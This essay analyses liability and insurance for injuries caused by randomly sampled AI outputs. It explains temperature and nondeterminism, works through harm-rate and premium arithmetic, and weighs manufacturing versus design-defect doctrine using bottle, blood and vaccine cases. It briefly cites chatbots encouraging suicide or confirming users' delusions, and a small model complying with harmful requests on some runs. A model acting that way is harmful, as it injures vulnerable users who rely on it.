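# Liability and insurance for harms from randomly sampled AI outputs

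## How chance enters a model's output, and the legal and insurance terms needed

Generative AI systems such as chatbots produce each answer partly by chance. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and software draws one answer according to those probabilities. Almost all the answers a well-made system can give are harmless, but a service that handles enough questions will eventually give a harmful one. When such an answer injures someone, courts have to decide whether the companies behind the system must pay. Insurers have to set a price beforehand, so they need a rough estimate of how often this will happen. Both tasks are awkward because no person picked the harmful answer, and the next person to ask the same question will very probably get a good one.

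A *sampled output* is an answer that the software picks at random, using the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and sells or offers it. A *deployer* is a business that uses someone else's model in its own product or service.

### From scores to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The next token determines whether a support system responds to a customer's refund request by looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification or denying the request. The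 scores for these options are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, respectively.

Scores can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and divides each result by their sum, 19.125. The resulting probabilities are 63.7 percent for the order lookup, 20.2 percent for escalation, 14.2 percent for clarification and 1.9 percent for denial.

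The software then draws a token by generating a number between 0 and 1 and checking where it falls. The system looks up the order if the number is below 0.637, escalates if it is between 0.637 and about 0.839, and issues a denial if it is above roughly 0.981. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

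Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Two successive draws at one in a thousand each are therefore enough to produce a one-in-a-million answer, if the remaining tokens are almost certain to follow. There are also too many possible answers for anyone to read in advance. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10 to the power of 94 possible sequences of only twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

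The "random" number comes from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a value called a seed. If the seed, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the input text, the settings and the numerical conditions all stay the same, the model produces the same answer every time. Chance here refers to the limits of what the developer and the user can foresee. An engineer who had recorded all these conditions could in principle reproduce the answer.

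### Temperature, and what happens at zero

Developers can adjust how adventurous the draw is with a setting called temperature, written T. The software divides every score by T before applying softmax:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature piles probability onto the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. For the refund example, Hydari and Iqbal get these figures:

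| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Other settings remove the least likely tokens from the draw. All of these controls act on a token's probability, which is an imperfect guide to whether it will hurt anyone. For example, a wrong digit in a dose may be the second most likely token, so these settings may leave it in the draw.

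At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would require division by zero, so the software uses greedy decoding, which takes the top-scoring token each time instead of drawing one at random. This is at best a partial remedy for random harm, because it makes errors repeatable without necessarily making them rarer. If the top-scoring answer to a question is harmful, everyone who asks that question will get it.

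Even the repeatability is incomplete. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0; if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server running a language model processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The tokens' scores then differ in their last digits. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, it can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may change too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same mechanism and notes that it appears in live services as well as in offline tests.

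*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which engineers gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then swapped in calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. A developer can therefore get near-perfect repeatability by accepting slower output, so the variation that remains at temperature zero is partly an economic decision.

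Often only a model's developer can control how random its output is, and a deployer such as a hospital or an app maker cannot change it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses the model's reasoning mode. They cannot switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra, though they can on some of the smaller GPT-6 models. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on its Opus models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and adds that on earlier models a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs". Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells users to leave the setting out.

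Health answers vary in practice. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) collected repeated answers to the same health questions through the same access route and found that the webpages in them overlapped by only 17 to 18 percent on average. Sampling may not be the whole cause, since live search results can change between requests. Safety decisions can also vary, at least in small older models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B across 20 combinations of seed and temperature and found that it treated 32 percent of harmful requests inconsistently, for instance by refusing on one run and complying on another.

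### Why rare harms become certain at scale

The *harm rate* is the probability that an answer is harmful. For a single question, it is the total probability of all the harmful answers the model might give. For a service, it is the average of that probability over the questions people send. A service-wide rate of one in a million could mean that every question carries that risk, or that one question in ten thousand carries a risk of one in a hundred and the rest carry none. Both cases have the same expected number of harmful answers.

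Call the harm rate p. The chance that one answer is safe is 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that n answers are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expected number of harmful answers is simply n × p. For a harm rate of one in a million:

| Answers given | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
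| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100 million | 100 | certain, for any practical purpose |

The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It approximates the probability of at least one harmful output as n × p, the number of queries times the chance per query, which equals 1. This approximation works only when n × p is small. One is the correct daily average, but about 37 percent of days would have no harmful outputs. The paper's broader point still holds, since people query language models billions of times a day.

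The top row matters as much as the bottom one because a developer who checks 10,000 answers before release has a 99 percent chance of finding no harmful ones, even if the system will later produce a hundred a year.

### A medical assistant with fixed numbers

Suppose a developer offers a medical-information assistant that gives 100 million relevant answers a year, with a harm rate of one in a million. About 100 of those answers are harmful, or one every three or four days. Most do no damage, because the reader notices the mistake, asks a pharmacist or never acts on the advice. One in ten injures someone, and each injury costs $500,000. The *expected loss*, meaning the number of claims expected in a period multiplied by their average cost, is then:

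100 million × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × $500,000 = $5 million a year

That is five cents per answer. This figure is based on every injury leading to a successful claim. A real developer would pay less, because some injured people will never connect the injury to the answer and others will fail to prove the connection.

The harm rate of one in a million is an assumption, and it is low for older systems. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged between 5 and 13 percent of the answers from four chatbots to be unsafe, although "unsafe" there covers much more than the rare injurious answer in the example. The assumed rate represents a system that a careful developer has already made very safe. Such a system is the hard case for the law because nobody can point to obvious carelessness.

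Independent draws would also make the yearly totals fairly steady. With an average of 100 harmful answers a year, the count would be between 80 and 120 in roughly nineteen years out of twenty. This holds only if the harm rate is what the developer thinks it is. A faulty update that tripled the rate would triple the losses, and averaging over more users would not prevent this.

### Who bears the loss: insurance terms

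To cover a bill of this kind, a developer may buy liability insurance, which pays sums the policyholder legally owes to people it has harmed. The *premium* is the price of the policy. It has to cover the claims the insurer expects to pay, its running costs, and a margin in case its estimates are wrong. The *deductible* is the part of the loss the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, and the *policy limit* is the most the insurer will pay.

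Suppose the developer has a policy with a deductible of $1 million a year and a limit of $10 million above that. In an average year, the ten injuries cost $5 million, of which the developer pays $1 million and the insurer $4 million. If the true harm rate is three times the assumed rate, an average year instead has thirty injuries, which cost $15 million. The developer pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the developer owes the remaining $4 million, which it may not have.

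The insurer can buy *reinsurance*, which is insurance for its own losses. If a reinsurer had agreed to cover whatever the insurer paid above $6 million, the bad year would cost the insurer $6 million and the reinsurer $4 million.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, hope that insurance will encourage safety as well as compensate for losses. Insurers can give developers a reason to meet safety standards by charging less to those who do, much as car insurers reward careful drivers. They also observe that in many industries liability rules create the demand for insurance. A developer that owes nothing for a harmful answer does not need a policy against it, and an insurer asked for such a policy has to know what the law would make the developer pay.

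### When the law makes someone pay: liability terms

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person, as claimant, has to show what the defendant should have done differently. *Strict liability* is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, so a company may have to pay even if it took reasonable care.

American law holds sellers liable for injuries from defective products and recognizes three kinds of defect. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how they developed. In the mid-twentieth century, the typical case involved a *manufacturing defect*, a departure of the individual product from its intended design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The maker is liable however careful it was, in part because a customer could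 hardly prove what went wrong on the assembly line, and because the maker can spread the cost over all its buyers through prices or insurance.

A *design defect* is a danger that is present in every copy of a product, even when made as designed, and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Most American courts now apply some form of *risk-utility test*, weighing the cost of a safer design against the harm it would prevent. Under an older *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The remaining kind of defect, *inadequate warning*, is a seller's failure to tell users about risks that are not obvious, and courts generally ask whether the seller's warnings were reasonable.

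Lawyers often describe all of this as strict liability, as Weil and colleagues do in their short definition. The label fits manufacturing defects well and the others less well. Sharkey calls the risk-utility test "negligence-inflected", and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) likewise notes that a design-defect inquiry can resemble a negligence inquiry, because the court compares the product with alternative designs. The type of defect can greatly change what the developer owes. If the assistant's harmful answers count as manufacturing defects, the developer owes the full $5 million a year however careful it was. If they count as design defects, claimants must usually show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, and the same ten people may get nothing if no such design exists and the developer took proper care.

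These defect rules apply only to products. Service providers, such as doctors and architects, are ordinarily liable only for negligence. Gabison and Xian point out that software has features of both products and services, and Sharkey argues that AI should count as a product because it can cause harm on a large scale.

In one of the ten injuries, a man asks the assistant whether it is safe to take two common medicines together. It is not, and if he asked a million times, 999,999 of the answers would warn him. The answer he gets leaves out the warning, and he takes both. Afterwards, the developer's engineers check the records and find that the weights and the sampler worked as built, even though nobody wanted this answer. The weights on the server match those the company tested and released. The software computed the probabilities correctly, the random number came from the proper generator,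 and the draw followed the settings. When the engineers ask the assistant the same question again, the warning appears.

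## The case for a manufacturing defect

The man who took the two medicines has the most to gain if a court treats the answer he got as a manufacturing defect. He would have to prove that the answer was not what the developer meant to supply, but not that anyone was careless or that a safer assistant was possible. The engineers have already given him evidence of this, because the warning appeared when they asked the same question again.

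He would rely on section 2(a) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, published this summary of American case law in 1998. Restatements do not bind courts, but many courts adopt them. Under section 2(a), which *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) quotes, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it.

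### Why the maker pays for a bad bottle

Sharkey's example of the exploding bottle comes from the California Supreme Court case *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a restaurant refrigerator when the fourth one broke in her hand and gave her a deep five-inch cut. Another employee threw the pieces away, and Escola's side conceded that it could not show any specific careless act.

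The majority upheld her award through a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. The judges reasoned that sound bottles do not ordinarily explode when handled carefully, and that a careful bottler would ordinarily have caught an unsound one. The bottler had evidence that it checked the pressure and looked for flaws in the glass at several stages. The court left the jury to decide whether that evidence overcame the inference.

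Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win but thought the court's reasoning "needlessly circuitous". He argued that if a jury could find against a bottler regardless of its evidence of care, the bottler was already liable without negligence, and the court should say so. His opinion gives the familiar reasons for strict liability, that customers cannot investigate a factory and that makers can spread the cost. He added that makers, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and guard against the recurrence of others. He conceded that such injuries happen intermittently and haphazardly, but wrote that for the public as a whole they were "a constant risk and a general one".

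That describes a sampled output well. The developer of the medical assistant can predict that its product will injure about ten people this year, though not which ten, and it can collect five cents an answer to pay them.

The evidence about testing in *Escola* also applies to sampled AI outputs. A chemical engineer from the glassmaker testified that the company took a sample from each mold every three hours, or about one bottle in 600, and held it for a minute at nine or more times the normal pressure. He called these tests "pretty near" infallible. They probably were for detecting a faulty mold that spoils one bottle after another, but they would rarely catch an isolated crack. If one bottle in a million had such a crack, a factory making 100 million bottles would test about 167,000 of them and have only a 15 percent chance of testing any of the 100 cracked ones.

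Traynor was alone in his view in 1944, but he later wrote the majority opinion that made it the law of California, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), as Peck recounts in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* (2022). The American Law Institute then put strict liability into section 402A of its second Restatement, and courts across the country adopted it. The third Restatement later distinguished manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Traynor's rule survives in its strict form in section 2(a).

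### Bad units that nobody can prevent

A developer will argue that nobody knows how to build a language model with a harm rate of zero. European courts have rejected a similar argument from bottlers.

In 1990 a nine-year-old German girl was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar when a bottle exploded and injured her. Her case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 1995). German law excuses a producer if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, and no inspection could find every damaged bottle. The court held that this excuse applies only to design defects, not to manufacturing defects. German lawyers call a unit with a manufacturing defect an *Ausreißer* (outlier), and the producer is liable for the harm it causes even if the defect was unavoidable.

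A later German judgment, which Burckhardt (2013) discusses, clarifies when a producer can claim that it could not have known of a defect. The test is whether anyone could have recognized the general risk of the chosen design, not the fault in the particular unit. An AI developer would then have little to argue, since the whole industry knows that models sometimes give harmful answers.

The Austrian Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1997 in another mineral-water case. According to the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, the court held the bottler liable even though its production matched the current level of science and technology and largely prevented faults.

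Infected blood is a closer match for a sampled output, because blood can be infected even when nothing goes wrong in processing. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for much of the period the blood service had no test that could detect it. Mr Justice Burton treated the infected bags as "non-standard" products and held the service liable. He did not allow the service to argue that the infections were unavoidable. He also considered whether the public had accepted that some bags would be infected, and found that they had not, because nobody had told them.

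Soon afterwards, *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products in the United Kingdom and Germany* predicted that the decision would apply to most British product liability cases. English judges have since retreated from parts of it. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the High Court criticized sorting products into standard and non-standard, and held that a court may consider whether the risk was avoidable. *Gee v DePuy* (2018) largely agreed. Both cases concerned artificial hips that matched their design, so neither court had to decide whether a maker is liable for a unit that departs from its design. Still, an English developer could now at least argue that the risk was unavoidable, which Burton refused to consider.

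In the United States, by contrast, nearly every state passed a statute protecting blood suppliers after the Illinois Supreme Court held a hospital strictly liable for infected blood in 1970. The third Restatement also excludes human blood from its product liability rules. Legislatures evidently thought strict liability was too expensive for a product that patients could not do without. AI developers may ask for the same protection.

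### The harmful answer as the odd one out

When applied to the medical assistant, the argument treats each answer as a unit of a product. The developer supplies 100 million answers a year to people who mostly use them without inspecting them, as Coca-Cola's customers used bottles. The intended design of an answer is what the developer wants answers to be like. Large developers put this in writing, and OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how their models should behave. No developer wants an answer about a dangerous pair of medicines to leave out the danger. The man's answer left it out, while 999,999 out of a million answers would have included it. His answer departed from its intended design, so the developer owes him compensation however carefully it trained and tested the model.

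In one respect, the user is better off than Escola. Her bottle had been in the restaurant for at least 36 hours, so she needed evidence that nobody had damaged it there. His answer went straight from the developer's server to his screen. He contributed only the question, and the log will show whether he tried to trick the assistant.

The weakest step is treating each answer as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot app proceed, but it treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). If the product is the app, the answer the man received is something the product did, and he has no defective unit to point to. The ruling is an awkward precedent for treating the words themselves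 as the defective product, though it hardly settles how to classify a random error, because it is an early ruling from a single trial court on a complaint about design defects.

The analogy with the bottle fails when the product is the app or the model behind it. Escola's bottle was presumably different from the others in the case, whereas every user of the medical assistant draws on the same weights and faces the same one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer. For this reason, Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that even blatant model malfunctions are probably not manufacturing defects. Lawyers generally use that term for a flaw in the construction of a particular item, and he thinks a flaw throughout the product line is more accurately a matter of design.

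The developer can also argue that its sampler met its specification. The specification is a set of probabilities, and a very unlikely draw is consistent with it. Similarly, a coin that lands heads twenty times in a row can still be fair, since a fair coin does this about once in a million attempts.

The objection that the sampler worked as designed does not settle the question, because a bottler could raise it too. A bottler's furnace, molds and inspection routine together produce cracked bottles at some steady rate, and all of them may be running as intended when a cracked bottle is made. Courts still hold the bottler liable because they compare the bottle with its design drawing, regardless of how well the factory followed its procedures. Whether the sampler worked as designed therefore matters only if the answer has no equivalent of that drawing. The nearest equivalent is the developer's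 published rules of behavior, but these are much looser. They set out aims, such as being accurate about health, and leave the wording of each answer to the model.

Under current American law, the man would probably lose this argument if the system ran as designed. He would have a much better case if the engineers found that it had not. For example, if a damaged file had changed some of the weights on one server, its answers would come from a model that the company had never tested or meant to sell. That is as clear a departure from the intended design as a cracked bottle. The rounding differences that sometimes change an answer at temperature zero fall between these cases. The user gets a token that would not have ranked first in an exact calculation, but the engineers knew that their faster routines would sometimes do this and chose them anyway.

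### Bad training data as the defect

Herbosch looks for the manufacturing defect at an earlier stage, in the training data. He considers two definitions of an AI product. The broad one includes the training process, the finished parameters (the weights) and the operations that turn a question into an answer. Training is then part of the design, and a flaw in it is a design defect. The narrow one includes only the parameters and operations. Training data then resembles a component used up in making them, like sand in glassmaking, and substandard data is a manufacturing defect. Herbosch finds a "compelling case" for classifying inadequate data this way, but he says the right definition probably depends on the circumstances, including whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training. He knows of no established case law on the point.

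His proposal partly avoids Ramakrishnan's objection. A bad load of sand can weaken every bottle a factory makes in a week, and the bottles still have manufacturing defects because the factory never meant to use bad sand. Likewise, a corrupt dataset can affect every answer a model gives. However, this argument requires an intended dataset that differs from the one actually used. If the developer's rules excluded withdrawn medical papers and a software error let 4,000 of them in, the difference is easy to see. But if the developer chose to train on a large part of the internet, errors included, it got the data it meant to use, and a complaint about that choice is hard to distinguish from a complaint about design.

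Clean training data does not reduce the rate of harm from sampled outputs to zero. Herbosch himself says that incorrect data is only one source of errors, and that an occasional wrong output does not by itself make a system defective. The man with the two medicines could use this theory if he traced his answer to an incorrect source in the training data, but not if the data about the medicines was correct and the model happened to sample a wrong answer.

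### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Escola never found out what was wrong with her bottle. In such cases, Section 3 of the third Restatement allows a court to infer a defect without proof of what it was, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes were not solely responsible. The usual cases are malfunctions, in which a product fails to do its obvious job. Ramakrishnan notes that many states let plaintiffs reach the jury this way by showing a clear malfunction, and that lawyers regard the rule as the product liability version of *res ipsa loquitur*.

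An assistant for medical questions that leaves out a dangerous interaction has failed at its obvious job. It is harder to say whether such a failure ordinarily comes from a defect, because even language models as sound as anyone can build sometimes give wrong answers, whereas a sound bottle does not explode when handled carefully.

Suppose ten medical assistants on the market answer the same number of questions. Nine have a harm rate of one in a million, and the tenth, which was carelessly built, has a rate of one in ten thousand. About 92 percent of harmful answers will then come from the tenth, so a jury that knows only that an answer was harmful has good reason to suspect its maker. That reason disappears if the developer proves that its assistant is one of the nine. This inference is therefore useful mainly because it pushes developers to produce evidence of their harm rates, and a developer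 with a low, well-documented rate should usually be able to rebut it.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to import a malfunction rule of this kind into negligence law. A claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, or if it violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. His main examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions. He thinks such behavior is strong evidence that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. This inference is persuasive for behavior that a model produces readily, but less so for a one-in-a-million output, which even thorough testing may not reveal. Ramakrishnan would let the developer defend itself by showing that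 it took reasonable care, roughly as the majority in *Escola* allowed the bottler to do. Traynor's objection to that arrangement applies here too, since juries may hold developers liable for negligence even when they were careful.

### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

The danger for claimants discussed so far is that a harmful answer will not count as a departure from the intended design. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has the opposite concern. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, July 2026), he argues that the third Restatement would make developers strictly liable for far too much. Courts may hear more of his view because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

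Geistfeld's argument depends on how engineers specify a safety device's purpose. A carmaker intends an airbag to inflate when sensors register certain physical triggers. If the airbag meets that specification and a passenger is hurt anyway, it has not malfunctioned, because the outcome is not contrary to what the carmaker demonstrably intended (its "manifest intent"). AI developers usually state their safety aims as harms to prevent, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so the intended design is the safe outcome itself. Whenever one of these harms occurs, the product has departed from its maker's intent. Under the Third Restatement, this is a malfunction and brings strict liability, even if the developer designed the safeguard well and nobody could have avoided the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because a developer incurs it by adding a safeguard that is less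 than perfect.

Suppose the medical assistant would give 1,000 harmful answers a year without a filter, and one in ten of those would injure someone. A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers reduces yearly injuries from 100 to 10. Each of the ten people still injured can claim $500,000 from the developer because the filter failed to stop the kind of answer it was designed to stop. The developer pays $5 million. A competitor with no filter injures 100 people, but none of them can make this claim because there was no filter to fail.

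However, if the filter was affordable, the people it would have saved can argue that the competitor's product had a design defect because it lacked one. In the example, 90 people could make this argument, with $45 million at stake. The perfection tax therefore distorts the comparison most when a safeguard is optional, either because it is so expensive that a court would not expect it or because it is so new that claimants cannot show it was available. Those may be the safeguards that most depend on a developer's goodwill, so Geistfeld's concern still matters, but it does not apply to every safety measure a developer might add.

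A developer could also easily avoid the tax by describing its filter as a device for reducing harmful answers to one in a million. Ten injuries a year would then be within the specification, much as an injury is within the airbag's. A rule that made $5 million depend on the wording of a design document would be a poor one, and it would encourage developers to be vague about what their safeguards are supposed to do. This supports Geistfeld's view that intent is the wrong test for AI malfunctions.

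### Going back to what consumers expect

Geistfeld would replace intent with the consumer-expectations test of section 402A. That section, which Peck quotes, made sellers liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". An official comment said that a product had to be dangerous "beyond that which would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer who purchases it". Most lawyers assume the drafters had manufacturing defects in mind. Building on work by the torts scholar Michael Green, Geistfeld argues that they meant malfunctions that disappoint consumers, and that section 402A rests on a kind of warranty that tort law attaches to every product. A seller cannot disclaim this warranty, and the injured person need not have bought the product from the seller or given the notice that contract law requires.

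A court would then ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned about a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to be free of risk. An injury alone would therefore no longer prove a malfunction, and the perfection tax would disappear.

Geistfeld can claim support from existing law. Keating (2022), in *Should the Expectations of Consumers Matter?*, a review of an earlier article by Geistfeld, reports that most states have declined to rely on the risk-utility test alone. In the earlier article, Geistfeld explains why consumer expectations are a good test for malfunctions. Buyers have firm ideas about what a product should do, but they cannot recognize a defective unit before buying it or check the factory's quality control, and strict liability makes up for this lack of information. With designs, buyers often do not know how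 safe a product could be, so Geistfeld would ask what a well-informed consumer would want. Keating admires the theory but doubts that it gives courts enough guidance, since well-informed people differ in how much safety they want.

A sampled output falls between these two cases. The man firmly expected the answer to his question to mention any serious danger, but he probably had no expectation about how often the assistant gets such questions wrong. He wins if the court considers what he expected of the answer, but if it considers what he expected of the assistant as a whole, the result depends on what the developer told him.

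### How much a warning can do

Chatbots commonly warn that they can make mistakes. If that warning is adequate, the remedy does far more than abolish the perfection tax, because the same warning would be just as true of an assistant that gave harmful answers one time in ten, and users of both would have been told to expect errors. Geistfeld requires the warning to be adequate, which for a medical assistant presumably means saying what kinds of mistakes it makes and roughly how often. A warning that "about one answer in a million omits a serious danger" would be enough.

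With a warning like that, the court can no longer decide the case by reading the answer, because every harmful answer is one of the rare failures the warning mentioned. A claimant has to show that the assistant fails more often than the developer said, which requires evidence about millions of answers to other people. If the true rate is three in a million, the assistant is more dangerous than its users had reason to expect, and thirty people a year are injured instead of ten. If the true rate is one in a million, the ten injured people get nothing under this test. This leaves them in much the same position as under a negligence rule, although Geistfeld calls his rule strict liability.

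The warning also gives the user little to act on. Someone who reads that a motorcycle is dangerous can ride slowly or take the bus. The man with the medicines asked the assistant because he did not know whether they were safe together, and the wrong answer he received looked like any other. His only precaution would have been to check every answer with a pharmacist, which would have left him little need for the assistant. Repeating the warning beside each answer may not help either because, as Herbosch points out, people who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them.

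A warning can also have the same effect as a disclaimer. Geistfeld's tort warranty is supposed to hold despite disclaimers, so "we are not responsible for errors" would have no effect. But "this assistant makes errors" might defeat the same claim by lowering what the user could expect. The two differ in principle, because a warning gives people information while a disclaimer only takes away a right. A court could preserve the difference by requiring warnings to give specific, accurate error rates and by taking advertising into account. A developer that promotes its assistant as a trustworthy source of medical information should have trouble arguing that its customers expected otherwise.

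Burton's reasoning in the blood case would have allowed the same move. He held the blood service liable partly because the public did not know that some bags were infected. If the service had announced the risk and the public had accepted it, infected bags might not have counted as defective, and the patients who caught hepatitis might have received no compensation. Whether this seems fair depends a good deal on how free the patients were to refuse the transfusion.

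### People who never saw the warning

Suppose the man takes both medicines, faints at the wheel and hits a cyclist. She has never used the assistant and knows nothing about its warnings. American courts have allowed bystanders to bring strict product liability claims since the California Supreme Court did so in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), so she can sue the developer. But the test was written for buyers and users. Ramakrishnan quotes the torts scholar Aaron Twerski's objection that it is "unworkable for third parties and bystanders who have no expectations whatsoever."

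If the court uses the driver's expectations, a warning that the cyclist never saw defeats her claim. Ramakrishnan cites a similar case, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), as an example of the problem. Someone had made a bomb out of fertilizer, and the court dismissed a victim's claim against the manufacturer because she could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. The law on warnings does not help the cyclist either. According to Herbosch, a developer must warn the people who use a system or oversee its use, but need not warn the person it harms. In medicine, it may be enough to warn the physician. A patient whose hospital relies on the assistant could therefore be bound by a warning that only the hospital received.

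The alternative is to use the expectations of the general public, which is closer to the European approach. Ramakrishnan thinks that moving from consumer expectations to "legitimate safety expectations" would be one of the easier reforms of product liability law, though he doubts that courts or legislatures are keen to make it. The cyclist would then have a strong claim, since cyclists don't expect to be run over because of a chatbot's mistake, and a notice on the driver's screen doesn't change that. But the developer would again pay for every such accident, however rare its errors and however good its safeguards, so the perfection tax would return for bystanders. The developer could also owe the cyclist full compensation but owe none to the driver, who had read the warning, for the same chatbot answer.

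## The case for a design defect

The developer's best reply to the man with the two medicines is that it didn't design individual answers, including his. Training adjusts a model's weights to make good answers likely and bad ones unlikely, and engineers then choose the temperature and other sampling settings. The design is the resulting rule, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to every question. That rule allowed an answer without the warning, so the product worked as designed when it injured him, and any claim he has is that the design should have been safer.

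Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a language model can produce any sequence of words, including every harmful one, unless another setting removes tokens from the draw. Training makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't fully eliminate them. This partly supports a developer who argues that some harmful answers are unavoidable. But every developer knows this when it chooses to sell a model, so one that relies on the argument can hardly call a harmful answer an unforeseeable accident.

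### Switching the randomness off

Suppose a rival sells a medical assistant that runs at temperature zero. For one question in a million, the top-ranked answer is harmful. It also gives 100 million answers a year, so it too produces about 100 harmful ones and injures about ten people. Every copy has the same errors, and they recur whenever someone repeats the question, so they look like design defects.

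If the first developer's harmful answers count as manufacturing defects, it owes $5 million a year, while the rival may owe nothing. Yet the two services differ only in temperature, a setting either company could change within hours. A developer could escape strict liability by setting the temperature to zero, even if this prevented no injuries. Engineers also choose the temperature for every copy, so the draws it permits seem to be part of the design.

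This argument is strong but does not settle the matter, because product liability law already treats equal amounts of harm differently. If one bottle in a million bursts in normal use, the defect is in the design when the bottler chose glass that was too thin, but in the manufacturing when the glass was thick enough and that bottle had a crack. However, an inspector could in principle find the cracked bottle before anyone touched it, while nobody could have picked out the man's copy of the assistant in advance.

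The setting also affects how easily anyone can find the error. At temperature zero, a tester who tries the bad question once will see the harmful answer. With sampling, the tester would have to ask the man's question about 693,000 times for a 50% chance of seeing the warning disappear. Courts originally adopted strict liability partly because injured people struggled to prove what went wrong, and sampling makes that harder. A court could take this difficulty seriously and still think that "manufacturing defect" is the wrong name for the problem.

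### A vaccine made as intended

The oral polio vaccine that most American children received from the 1960s to the 1990s contains a live, weakened virus. The virus produces immunity by multiplying in the gut, but it can mutate back into a form that causes paralysis. In the United States, this happened about once in every 2.4 million doses. The vials matched their specification, and nobody could predict which recipient would fall ill.

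In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a 39-year-old man caught polio after taking the vaccine at a mass immunization clinic. The risk for an adult was roughly one in a million. The federal appeals court considered whether the vaccine's benefits justified selling it despite the risk, rather than treating his dose as badly made. It thought they did, but held that Wyeth had a duty to make sure recipients got a warning so they could decide for themselves.

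The medical assistant is more like the vaccine than like Escola's bottle. The company makes the product as it intends, and the product harms a few people by chance. On this reasoning, the man would have no claim if the assistant did far more good than harm, its users had an adequate warning and nobody could offer a safer version.

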